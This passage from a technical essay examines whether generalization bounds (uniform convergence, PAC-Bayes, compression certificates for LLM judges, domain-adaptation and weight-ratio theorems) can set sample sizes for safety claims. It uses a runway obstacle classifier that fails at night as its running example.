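Theorists have tried to shrink the hypothesis class to the functions that gradient descent returns by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number, for example through the distance between the trained weights and their initial values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested several such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST samples of different sizes. With very small training batches, the test error fell with the number of examples as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew as $m^{0.68}$ or faster, because the weights moved further from their initial values when there were more examples to fit. Doubling the training set cut the error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60% or more. A bound that grows with the training set is less useful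 to a developer choosing a sample size than one that is merely too large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the fault lies in uniform convergence, the requirement that the gap be small for all functions in a class at once. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs include a few measurements that indicate the correct answer and very many that are pure noise. Training sets the weights to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. On any input, the informative measurements then contribute 4 to the output in favour of the right answer. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 in the same direction, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise contributes only about 1 in either direction if there are a thousand noise measurements for each training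 example, so the classifier is right on nearly all new cases.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier gets every example in this reversed sample wrong, since 4 minus 32 is negative. A uniform bound has to hold for every pairing of a classifier that training might return with a likely sample. It may exclude a share $\delta$ of the samples, but these must be the same for all classifiers, so it cannot exclude every classifier's own reversed sample. The tightest possible uniform bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$, even if it covers only classifiers that training returns and whose true error is at most $\epsilon$.

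The same thing happened in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on random test points was small and kept falling with more training data.

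They acknowledge limits to their argument. It concerns two-sided bounds, which must also rule out an empirical error far above the true error, although a safety claim only needs to rule out one far below it. They add that nearly all existing techniques are two-sided, and that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, also fail in their examples. The argument also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalises large weights, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this reservation.

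The main reply came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accept that a uniform bound on the trained predictor $h$ can fail, and prove another such failure for linear regression with more measurements than examples. Their proposal is to apply the uniform bound to a stand-in $g$ that resembles $h$ but does not fit the noise, and to calculate the differences between the two separately:

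$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(h)-L_S(h)]=\mathbb{E}[L_D(h)-L_D(g)]+\mathbb{E}[L_D(g)-L_S(g)]+\mathbb{E}[L_S(g)-L_S(h)]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In the regression example, the stand-in is the predictor that the same procedure would have found with noise-free labels. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough.

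This reply seems convincing as an explanation of why such predictors generalise, but it does not help with planning, because only someone who already knows the noise-free labels can construct the stand-in for the regression problem. Part of the disagreement is also about what a theory should explain. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution, which is the situation of a developer with a runway archive.

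*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that does not use hypothesis classes. The bound depends on how far the test examples lie from the nearest training examples after the network's first layer transforms them. For one family of networks, it does not depend on the number of layers or units. On MNIST, it agreed with the true test error to within 22% on average. However, the family covers only training sets with no more examples than there are numbers in each input, which limits MNIST training sets to 784 examples. Calculating the bound also requires the test inputs and their correct answers, and a developer who has those can measure the test error directly.

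### Bounds that depend on the trained network

A VC bound is the same for every function in the class. A PAC-Bayes bound can be smaller for some functions than for others. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over all possible weight settings, the prior. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution $Q$, concentrated on settings that do well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $Q$:

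$$\mathrm{KL}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

$L_S(Q)$ and $L_D(Q)$ are the average empirical and true errors of networks drawn from $Q$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. On the left it compares the two error rates, and on the right it compares $Q$ with the prior. If networks with a wide range of weights around the trained values perform about equally well, $Q$ can be broad and its divergence from the prior stays moderate. A network that works only at very precise weights needs a narrow $Q$, which increases this divergence and makes the bound larger.

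Dziugaite and Roy searched for the $Q$ that gave the smallest bound, starting from trained networks with up to millions of parameters. On a two-class version of MNIST, they guaranteed true errors of at most 16% to 22%. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Held-out data gave a limit of around 3% for the same task, so the guaranteed limits were five to seven times as high. The guarantee also applies to a network that draws its weights afresh from $Q$ for every prediction, which developers would not normally deploy.

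Compression bounds can cover a single fixed network. The developer writes the trained network as a file of $b$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and gives each function a prior probability of at least $2^{-b}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The counting bound from the previous section requires about 3,500 images per bit for a gap of one percentage point. A network with a million 32-bit weights would need 111 billion images without compression and about 1.1 billion if its file could be compressed a hundredfold. Unlike the VC bound, this bound requires fewer images when training happens to find a simple function.

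Lotfi and colleagues used compression to derive bounds for language models in two 2024 papers. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The earlier method treats whole documents as the examples because successive tokens are not independent. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous bound then requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance. The later method counts tokens instead, which provides far more data points, but it bounds only the average loss if each next token were drawn again after the same preceding text. A low bound is therefore little evidence of how well the model does on new documents.

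Finzi and colleagues tightened the token version by exploiting the fact that loss varies less from token to token in better models. In their worked example, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits, which gives a gap of at most about 1.8 nats per token (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45, so the guarantee, though not vacuous, would also hold for a far worse model.

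### The certificates of 2025 and 2026

The best recent results take a finished large model as given and count only the bits that later training adds, rather than covering all the model's weights.

A prompt, the instructions given to a model, is one such addition. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for prompts chosen by their results on examples. There are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the counting bound needs about 1.1 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most one point. The paper therefore uses more informative priors, which favour some prompts over others before the search begins.

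Training can also add a small set of adjustments to frozen weights, most commonly through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed a guaranteed accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters, trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained one copy with an ordinary LoRA add-on, then trained a second copy, with far fewer adjustable numbers, to imitate it, and rounded those numbers to five possible values. The resulting add-on was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the original and kept 84% to 97% of its accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

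These guarantees needed between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks. In three of the four subject areas, the penalty for having only a finite number of tasks was 7 to 8 points. This penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 7 points to 1 would take 49 times as many tasks, or more than 20 million in each area.

The smallest samples come from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). The paper covers five judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The judges had up to 8 billion parameters and were adapted to four collections of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. In the most compact format, the adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter model fits into 80 bits, with a 2-bit number for each of its 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale.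 On the largest collection, this family of adaptations had a certified error of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA add-ons took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits on that collection and still gave vacuous bounds. The compact adaptations' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary ones.

The proof also requires that the frozen model be independent of the examples used for the certificate. Developers often train judges on public collections of unsafe text, so anyone relying on such a certificate would need to check whether the training data overlaps with those examples.

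Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues both calculate their certificates after training, because the formulas need the measured error and the length of the compressed file. A developer could fix the file format in advance and solve the formula for the sample size. With 80 bits, the bound of Lamb and colleagues would certify an error of at most 1% from about 7,000 examples if the judge labelled them all correctly. But nobody knows before training whether an 80-bit change can make the judge that accurate. On the largest collection, the penalty for 80 bits is under one percentage point, so most of the certified error of around 20% is the judge's measured error, and more examples would hardly lower the total. The calculation therefore gives a sample size that limits the gap between measured and true error, but not one that ensures the true error is low.

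A certificate of this kind saves the developer from setting aside test data, which matters when labelled examples are scarce. When they are plentiful, testing the model directly is more efficient, because 299 fresh cases without a mistake are enough to support the same 1% claim.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, also try to improve on fresh tests. They consider existing bounds too loose for judging a network in a given operational design domain. They propose proving mathematically that the network makes no mistakes in some region of inputs, and using the probability $p$ of that region in the bound. For large samples, their formula divides the required number of test cases by about $1+p$, which reduces the number by at most half. The developer also has to know $p$, which depends on the distribution of the inputs.

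### What the classical theory is still good for

Some researchers conclude that machine learning needs a different theory. In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) calls for "new robust foundations for machine learning itself". He objects to the assumption that training and test data share one distribution, not to the size of the numbers. He proposes extending Vapnik's analysis to distributions that may differ but come from the same random set, a mathematical object that fixes probabilities only within limits. This is a research agenda and does not yet give a sample size.

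The case against using the VC bound to plan sample sizes for large networks is strong even without that objection. The bound guarantees that training will come close to the best function in the class when there are far more examples than the VC dimension. Bapu and colleagues accept it for smaller networks when the distributions match, but reject it for networks with more parameters than the data can pin down. Large networks are usually of the second kind, so the result depends on which of the many well-fitting functions training selects, and the bound does not account for that.

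Defenders of the theory can point out that every certificate above has the same structure as the classical bounds, relating an empirical error to a measure of complexity divided by the number of examples. Each certificate got tighter when researchers found a better measure of complexity. The theory also explains why ordinary LoRA add-ons fail to get a certificate from 300,000 examples while an 80-bit change gets one from 792. Developers can use it to decide what to limit, namely the number of bits that training can change and the number of alternatives that the data are used to choose among, but they can't use it to work out how many examples the runway network needs.

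### Forecasting from learning curves

In practice, developers estimate data needs by extrapolation. They train the same kind of model on samples of increasing size, measure each model's error on held-out data, and fit a curve such as

$$\text{error}(m)=a+b\,m^{-c}$$

Here $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and $c$ is the rate at which the rest of the error shrinks as the sample grows. This learning curve reflects the actual data and training procedure, which the VC bound leaves out. It also gives an estimate before the developer collects the full sample.

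The estimated number of images can be very sensitive to the fitted curve. Suppose the runway network has an error of 4% after 10,000 images, and its error falls at the rate that Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, with $c=0.43$. If the remaining error $a$ is zero, reaching 1% takes about 250,000 images. With $c=0.35$ and $a$ still zero, it takes about 525,000. With $c=0.43$ and $a$ at 0.5%, it takes about 920,000, and if $a$ is above 1%, no number of images is enough. All of these curves may fit errors measured on a few small samples about equally well.

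For language models, researchers have fitted such curves over a wide range of sizes and call them scaling laws. The best-known one, which a DeepMind team led by Hoffmann published in 2022, predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$R(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computing forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best choice is to increase model size and data in proportion. Finzi and colleagues put the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, using a later re-estimate of the constants. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), the DeepMind team tested the law by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters,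 on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing power as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla surpassed other models of that class, such as GPT-3.

A scaling law thus gives a number of tokens before training starts, which the bounds do not. But that number is meant to make the best use of a computing budget, not to be the smallest sample that makes a model safe enough. Many developers deliberately train smaller models on more data than the law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The law is also a curve fitted to data, so it has no $\delta$ to limit the probability that the next model will depart from the curve. Finally, the law predicts average loss over all text, so a developer who wants to know how often a judge will pass an unsafe answer has to measure that error separately at several sample sizes and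 fit a curve to it.

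## What is left of the guarantee when operating data differ

Every sample size so far, from the VC bounds to the fitted learning curves, is meant to limit error on new cases from the training distribution. The runway classifier that fails on every night image has a true error of 0.1% on that distribution but 20% in operation.

A larger archive sample does not change this. The classifier makes about 10 mistakes on 10,000 archive images and about 1,000 on a million, so its error rate is about 0.1% in both cases. A developer might accept any classifier that labels 299 fresh archive images correctly, the smallest test that supports a claim of at most 1% error. The classifier that fails at night would pass this test with probability $0.999^{299}$, or about 74%. A pass would be correct, because the classifier's error rate on archive images is below 1%.

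Someone who looked through the 1,000 mistakes would soon notice that they were all night images. But the classifier has already met its target, so the developer has little reason to look. The pattern is easy to spot only because people already sort images into day and night. Mistakes on images of wet concrete in low sun might look random.

### When training never shows the difference

The archive at least contains a few night images, but Aaronson and colleagues describe a case where the training and operating data do not overlap at all. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. The top-left pixel is red in every training photo but yellow in every photo the network sees in use. The network may have learned the intended rule, or one that agrees with it when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when the pixel is yellow. A network can represent both rules about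 equally easily, and both fit every training photo, but the second is wrong on every new photo. Collecting more photos with a red pixel cannot distinguish the rules, however many are added, because both rules give the same answers on all of them.

A linear classifier can have the same problem. Suppose the runway developer adds an eleventh measurement, a flag that is 0 for the old camera model and 1 for a new one. All the archive images come from the old model, so the flag's weight has no effect on the training error, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. If that value is zero, the flag has no effect on the classifier's output for images from the new camera. If it is a large positive number, the classifier outputs "blocked" for all of them. The archive, the hypothesis class and the operating distribution are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the starting value,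 which is a detail of the training procedure.

Aaronson and colleagues trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed it in 1946 and later coined the word "grue" to illustrate it. In their version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Which idea is simpler depends on the words people grew up with. For people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen", green would be the complicated idea (grue until 2030, bleen afterwards). A guarantee for unseen conditions therefore needs some assumption about which rules to prefer. Aaronson and colleagues prefer rules that use few features, which lets them prove a guarantee even for distributions that do not overlap, as long as the distributions agree on the features in use.

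### Assumptions that are not enough

Unlabelled operating images are cheap, because a camera in service records them all day. A developer might hope to combine them with the labelled archive and prove a low operating error under some mild assumption about how the two distributions are related. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three common candidates:

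- Covariate shift: the correct answer for each input stays the same.
- Similar inputs: any region where two functions in the hypothesis class disagree has about the same probability in training and in operation.
- A good joint function: some function in the class has a low error on both distributions.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three assumptions: the training and operating inputs are similarly distributed, a single function in the class has low error on both datasets, and the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both (covariate shift). It proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough to guarantee successful learning without labelled operating data. The first two assumptions are enough together, and adding covariate shift to them does not improve the guarantee.

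Their counterexample for covariate shift and similar inputs uses points on a line, numbered in order from 1 to, say, 2,000. The training inputs are the odd points, all with the correct answer 0, and the operating inputs are the even points, all with the correct answer 1. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which answer 1 below some value and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point has two different answers. The inputs are also similar, because the fraction of training inputs that fall in any stretch of the line differs from the fraction of operating inputs that fall there by at most one thousandth. Yet a learner that fits the training data answers 0 everywhere and is wrong on essentially every operating input.

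A better learner would not solve this problem. In a second possible world, the even points all have the answer 0. The learner receives the same labelled odd points and unlabelled even points in both worlds. Whatever function it returns, its operating errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong on at least half of the cases in one of them. Therefore, for every learner and every sample size, some set of correct answers gives an operating error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

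The construction for covariate shift and a good joint function is similar. Let the training inputs spread over the line from 0 to 1, and the operating inputs all lie in the top hundredth. The correct answer in training is 1, except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. In operation, the answers are either all 1 or all 0. Again the training inputs in the top hundredth are odd points and the operating inputs are even points, so covariate shift holds in both cases. Both cases also have a good joint function. If the operating answers are all 1, the function that always answers 1 is perfect in operation and wrong on only 2% of the training data. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 is perfect in operation and wrong on only 1% of the training data. One of these two functions must be excellent, but the learner cannot determine which.

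The same example shows the danger of reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the operating inputs. Ordinary training chooses the threshold at 0.97, because 1% is less than 2%. Reweighted training depends mainly on the examples in the top hundredth and chooses the function that always answers 1. Either choice can be right on every case or wrong on every case, depending on which of the two worlds is the real one.

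### Could the counterexamples be too contrived?

The construction with odd and even points is artificial, but a similar problem arises with real images. As Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out, when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. If no input appears in both, any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift. Two runway photographs are practically never identical, so assuming that the same image always has the same correct answer places almost no restriction on the answers for new images. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives a case where covariate shift is plausible: doctors would probably give a patient the same diagnosis from X-rays taken on slightly different machines. It adds that a guarantee also requires overlapping inputs or a labelling rule whose mathematical form is known.

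Overlap alone does not make the problem easy either. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved an impossibility result even when every input is at least half as likely in training as in operation. In their setting, covariate shift also holds, and the learner knows that one of two functions, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect in operation.

To see why this is still hard, split the possible inputs at random into two halves, one with the answer 0 and the other with the answer 1. Training draws from both halves and operation from only one of them. A single labelled operating input would settle which half it is. Without labels, the learner needs an operating input that also appears in the training sample. This is the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once a group is about as large as the square root of the number of days in a year.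 The learner likewise needs a number of examples near the square root of the number of possible inputs, $N$. In his lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David gives the requirement for $s$ labelled training examples and $t$ unlabelled operating examples as

$$s+t\;\ge\;\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,N}$$

If each of the ten runway measurements could take 256 values, there would be $2^{80}$ possible inputs. At the runway's tolerances, the formula would give about a trillion images, although the learner only has to choose between two functions. Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled, which reduces the labelling needed but not the total number of images.

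The result depends on allowing the answers to be scattered at random over the inputs. Real obstacles do not appear and disappear when one measurement changes by 1/256. The slides therefore also assume that nearby inputs mostly have the same answer and that training examples are not too sparse where operating inputs are common. Under these assumptions, there is a guarantee for giving each operating input the answer of its nearest training example. But with ten measurements and $m$ training examples, the part of the error bound that depends on the sample shrinks only as $m^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes 2,048 times as many examples.

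### A bound with a distance term

Similar inputs and a good joint function do give a guarantee, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put it into a formula. Write $D$ for the training distribution and $D'$ for the operating distribution. For every function $h$ in the hypothesis class,

$$L_{D'}(h)\;\le\;L_D(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D,D')+\lambda$$

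The first term on the right is the true error on the training distribution, which the bounds of the earlier sections can control. The second is half of a distance between the two distributions. Two functions in the class may disagree with one probability in training and another in operation, and half the distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of functions. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of training error and operating error that any single function in the class achieves.

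The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the function with the best joint error.

1. If $h$ is wrong on an operating case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The operating error of $h$ is therefore at most the operating error of $h^*$ plus the probability that they disagree in operation.
2. That probability is at most the probability that they disagree in training, plus half the distance.
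3. When they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong, so the probability is at most the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the formula, because the two errors of $h^*$ together are $\lambda$.

In the runway example, one linear classifier outputs "blocked" for every dark image and "clear" for every bright one, and another outputs "clear" for every image. They disagree on exactly the night images, which make up 0.1% of the archive and 20% of the images in operation, so their disagreement rates on the two sets differ by 0.199. No other pair can have a larger difference, because only the proportions of day and night have changed. Half the distance is therefore 0.199.

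| Term | Value for the classifier that fails at night | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.001 | Labelled archive images |
| Half the distance | 0.199 | Unlabelled images from the archive and from operation |
| Best joint error | 0, if some linear classifier is right on every image | Labelled images from both |

The sum is 0.2, which is exactly this classifier's operating error, so the bound cannot be improved for it.

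More archive images can lower only the first term. Even for a classifier with no errors on the archive, the guarantee only limits the operating error to 19.9%, far above the target of 1%. To lower this bound, the developer has to change one of the distributions. For the distance term to fall to one percentage point, at least 19% of the training images would have to be night images. Alternatively, the operational design domain could exclude night landings. Operation would then consist entirely of day images, half the distance would be 0.001, and even the classifier that fails at night would have a guaranteed operating error of at most 0.2%.

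The floor arises from adding a distance to the training error, and a different kind of bound can go below it. If the archive error is at most 0.005%, the classifier is wrong on at most 5% of night images, which limits its operating error to 1%. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) describes such cases with a function that converts the training error into a limit on the operating error. In the runway example, this function multiplies small training errors by 200. In the red pixel example, even a training error of zero allows an operating error of up to 100%. Developers usually do not know the function in advance, and it is difficult to estimate.

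### What unlabelled data can measure

An older measure of how far apart two distributions are, the $L^1$ distance, is based on the largest difference in probability over all possible events, not just over disagreements between functions in the class. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) argues that this distance leads to very loose bounds because it ignores the hypothesis class, and that nobody can estimate it from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution. For example, the event "this is one of the 10,000 images in the archive sample" covers the whole archive sample and none of the operating sample, even if both come from the same distribution.

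Restricting the comparison to a class with a finite VC dimension removes this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show how to estimate the distance by training another classifier. The developer replaces the original labels with 0 for archive images and 1 for operating images, then looks for the function that best tells the two samples apart. Half the distance is 1 minus the sum of that function's error rates on the two samples. For the runway, the best rule is to call an image "operating" if it is dark. This rule misclassifies 0.1% of archive images and 80% of operating images, so the estimate of half the distance is $1-0.801$, or 0.199.

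The search has to cover every region where two functions in the original class can disagree, and finding exactly which region best separates the samples is usually computationally intractable. Developers therefore use the best region they can find. If another region separates the samples better, the estimated distance is too small, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

Sampling error adds to the bound as well. In the theorem, the extra term for $m'$ unlabelled images from each distribution is

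$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m')+\ln(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

For the runway classifier, with $d=11$, reducing it to one percentage point takes about 66 million images from each distribution. A developer who already knew that only the share of night images had changed could estimate that share to within one point from about 18,400 operating images, but could not use unlabelled images to establish that nothing else had changed.

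### The joint error, which nobody can see

The best joint error, $\lambda$, is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct labels for operating images. Suppose the best linear classifier for day and night together still gets half of the night images wrong. Its errors are 0.05% on the archive and 10% in operation, so their sum, $\lambda$, is about 10%, and the bound for the classifier that fails at night rises from 20% to about 30%. The unlabelled images would not reveal this increase, because they would be the same as before. A developer with enough labelled operating images to estimate $\lambda$ could use them to measure the operating error directly, and would not need the bound.

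Attempts to reduce the distance can increase the joint error without anyone noticing. A popular technique trains a network so that its internal representations of training and operating inputs have the same distribution. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which the distributions match and the training error is low, but the classifier still fails in operation.

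In a runway version of this example, the archive might contain only day images while the system operates only at night. The network reduces each image to a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are spread evenly over that range both by day and at night, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. Numbers below 0.5 mean "blocked" by day but "clear" at night, and numbers above 0.5 mean the opposite. Any function of these numbers that is right on every day image is therefore wrong on every night image, and the joint error is 100%. A developer who checked only the training error and the distance would miss this, because both could be zero.

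*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) generalised the distance to other loss functions. The average loss of one function measured against another can differ between training and operation. The discrepancy distance is the largest such difference over all pairs of functions in the class. With a loss that counts mistakes, it equals half the distance above, which is 0.199 for the runway. It also applies to systems that output a number, such as the distance to an obstacle in metres.

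Their bound replaces $\lambda$ with two other quantities: the lowest operating error in the class, and how often the best function for training disagrees with the best function for operation. The result can be much tighter. For example, if the class contains only one function, which is wrong on 10% of cases in both distributions, the earlier bound gives 30% and the new one gives 10%. But the new bound still adds the discrepancy, so for the runway it still cannot fall below 0.199, and the new quantities also depend on the correct answers in operation. The theorem also requires a symmetric loss, so it does not directly cover a loss that penalizes a missed obstacle more than a false alarm.

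### No guarantee does not mean failure

A second runway classifier might also be wrong on 0.1% of archive images, but make all its mistakes by day. Its operating error would be 0.08%, lower than in training, because day images are less common in operation. The distance bound is 20% for both this classifier and the one that fails at night, because the bound has to cover every function in the class with that training error, wherever its mistakes occur.

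The red-pixel example is more extreme. Two functions can disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow. They then agree on every training photo and disagree on every photo in use, so half the distance is 100 percentage points and the bound is vacuous. Yet Aaronson and colleagues remark that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail on such photos. They consider a small distance too strong a condition, one that is almost never met in the cases that matter in practice.

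The impossibility theorems state that for each learner there is some set of correct answers that defeats it, and in the proofs this set is constructed against that particular learner. The theorems do not show that the correct answers on an actual runway are of this kind. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as for machines.

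A developer making a safety claim, though, has to give a reason to expect success, not just point to the lack of a proof of failure. In practice, this means stating an assumption that other people can examine. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues suggest three requirements: an expert in the application should be able to judge whether the assumption holds, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression was that very few assumptions in use met all three. "The best joint error is small" has a precise form, but a pilot or an airport engineer could hardly judge it. "Only the proportion of night images will change" is easier to check against flight schedules and camera specifications, and much more informative.

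### Environments that never repeat

Some critics argue that no such assumption can ever hold. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human behaviour and its environment are not ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history does not equal the average over all the histories that could have happened. They conclude that the data in use never have the same distribution as the training data. Low error in training and testing would then provide no guarantee of future performance.

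This is partly correct. The classical theorems assume that training and operating data have the same distribution, and a low error on archive images does not by itself limit the error on other data. The night-image classifier example proves the second point without any claim about complex systems.

Some guarantee can still hold when the distributions differ. If the share of night images rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, half the distance between the distributions would be only 0.002. A classifier with a training error of 0.5% would still meet the 1% target, provided that the joint error was below 0.3%. How much of the guarantee survives depends on the size of the difference and on whether it affects the correct answers, neither of which can be inferred from the mere existence of a difference.

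Ergodicity is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the theorems to apply. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in every round. Average wealth over many players grows by 5% per round, while a typical player loses about 5% per round, so wealth is not ergodic. But the multipliers are independent and have the same distribution each round, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies when estimating how often the favourable one occurs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the argument has to rest on some property of those systems other than non-ergodicity. Conversely, even if an airport's weather repeated exactly every year, a classifier trained only on summer images would have no guarantee in winter.

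Landgrebe and Smith also expect tests with continually renewed, unseen material to show that machines cannot handle it. This is a prediction about measured performance, and the lack of a guarantee is not evidence for it. They acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

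## How many more samples a mismatch costs

The distance bound for the runway would stay at or above 19.9% however many archive images the developer collected. An archive error of at most 0.005% would still keep the operating error within the 1% target, so the developer can compensate for this shift by collecting enough archive images to guarantee that lower error.

### The weight ratio

Aaronson and colleagues prove a general theorem about how many examples this takes. It uses the weight ratio, which Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined in 2012:

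$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\;P_{D'}(E)\,\ge\,\epsilon}\;\frac{P_D(E)}{P_{D'}(E)}$$

As before, $D$ and $D'$ are the training and operating distributions, and $E$ is any set of inputs that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of operation. The weight ratio is the lowest ratio of training probability to operating probability among all such sets. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as some part of operation becomes rarer in training.

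The theorem assumes that one fixed rule gives the correct answers in both distributions. The sample size for a classifier that fits every training example then comes from the bound of Blumer and colleagues, with $\epsilon\rho(\epsilon)$ in place of $\epsilon$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any function in the class with an operating error of at least $\epsilon$. The inputs it gets wrong make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of operation.
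2. By the definition of the weight ratio, the same inputs make up at least a share $\epsilon\rho(\epsilon)$ of the training distribution, so the function's training error is at least that high.
3. With the number of examples that the bound gives for a tolerance of $\epsilon\rho(\epsilon)$, the probability that any such function fits all of them is at most $\delta$.

In the runway example, the sets with the lowest ratio consist entirely of night images, so $\rho(0.01)$ is 0.001 divided by 0.2, or 0.005. The tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.00005, and the closed formula gives about 32 million archive images instead of 91,000. The number of images grows by a factor of about 350, although the tolerance shrinks by a factor of only 200, because the formula also contains a logarithm of the tolerance.

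The table shows how the requirement changes if the archive has a different share of night images and operation still has 20%.

| Night share in training | Weight ratio | Training images needed | Night images among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 91,000 | 18,200 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 435,000 | 21,700 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 2.6 million | 25,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 31.7 million | 31,700 |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough | None |

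The total number of images varies by a factor of 350, but the number of night images varies by less than a factor of two. The developer is short of night images, and almost all of the 32 million images are day images collected with them. Photographing runways at night until the night share reaches 5% would have the same effect as enlarging the archive more than seventyfold.

If a condition that makes up at least 1% of operation never occurs in training, the weight ratio is zero and the theorem gives no sample size. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most of the cases that matter in practice are of this kind. The theorem can still give a sample size when the missing condition is rarer. Suppose fog makes up 0.5% of operation and is absent from the archive. Any set that makes up 1% of operation must then include images without fog, so the ratio is 0.0025 and the requirement is about 67 million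 images. The classifier may still be wrong on every foggy image, which would use up half of the tolerated error.

A high weight ratio is not enough by itself, because the theorem also requires that some function in the class fit the training data. In the hard case that Ben-David and Urner constructed, the weight ratio is at least one half, but the theorem does not apply because each of the two functions in the class is wrong on about half of the training data.

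Aaronson and colleagues also have a version for classes in which no function is perfect. The guaranteed operating error is then

$$\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{\rho}+\epsilon$$

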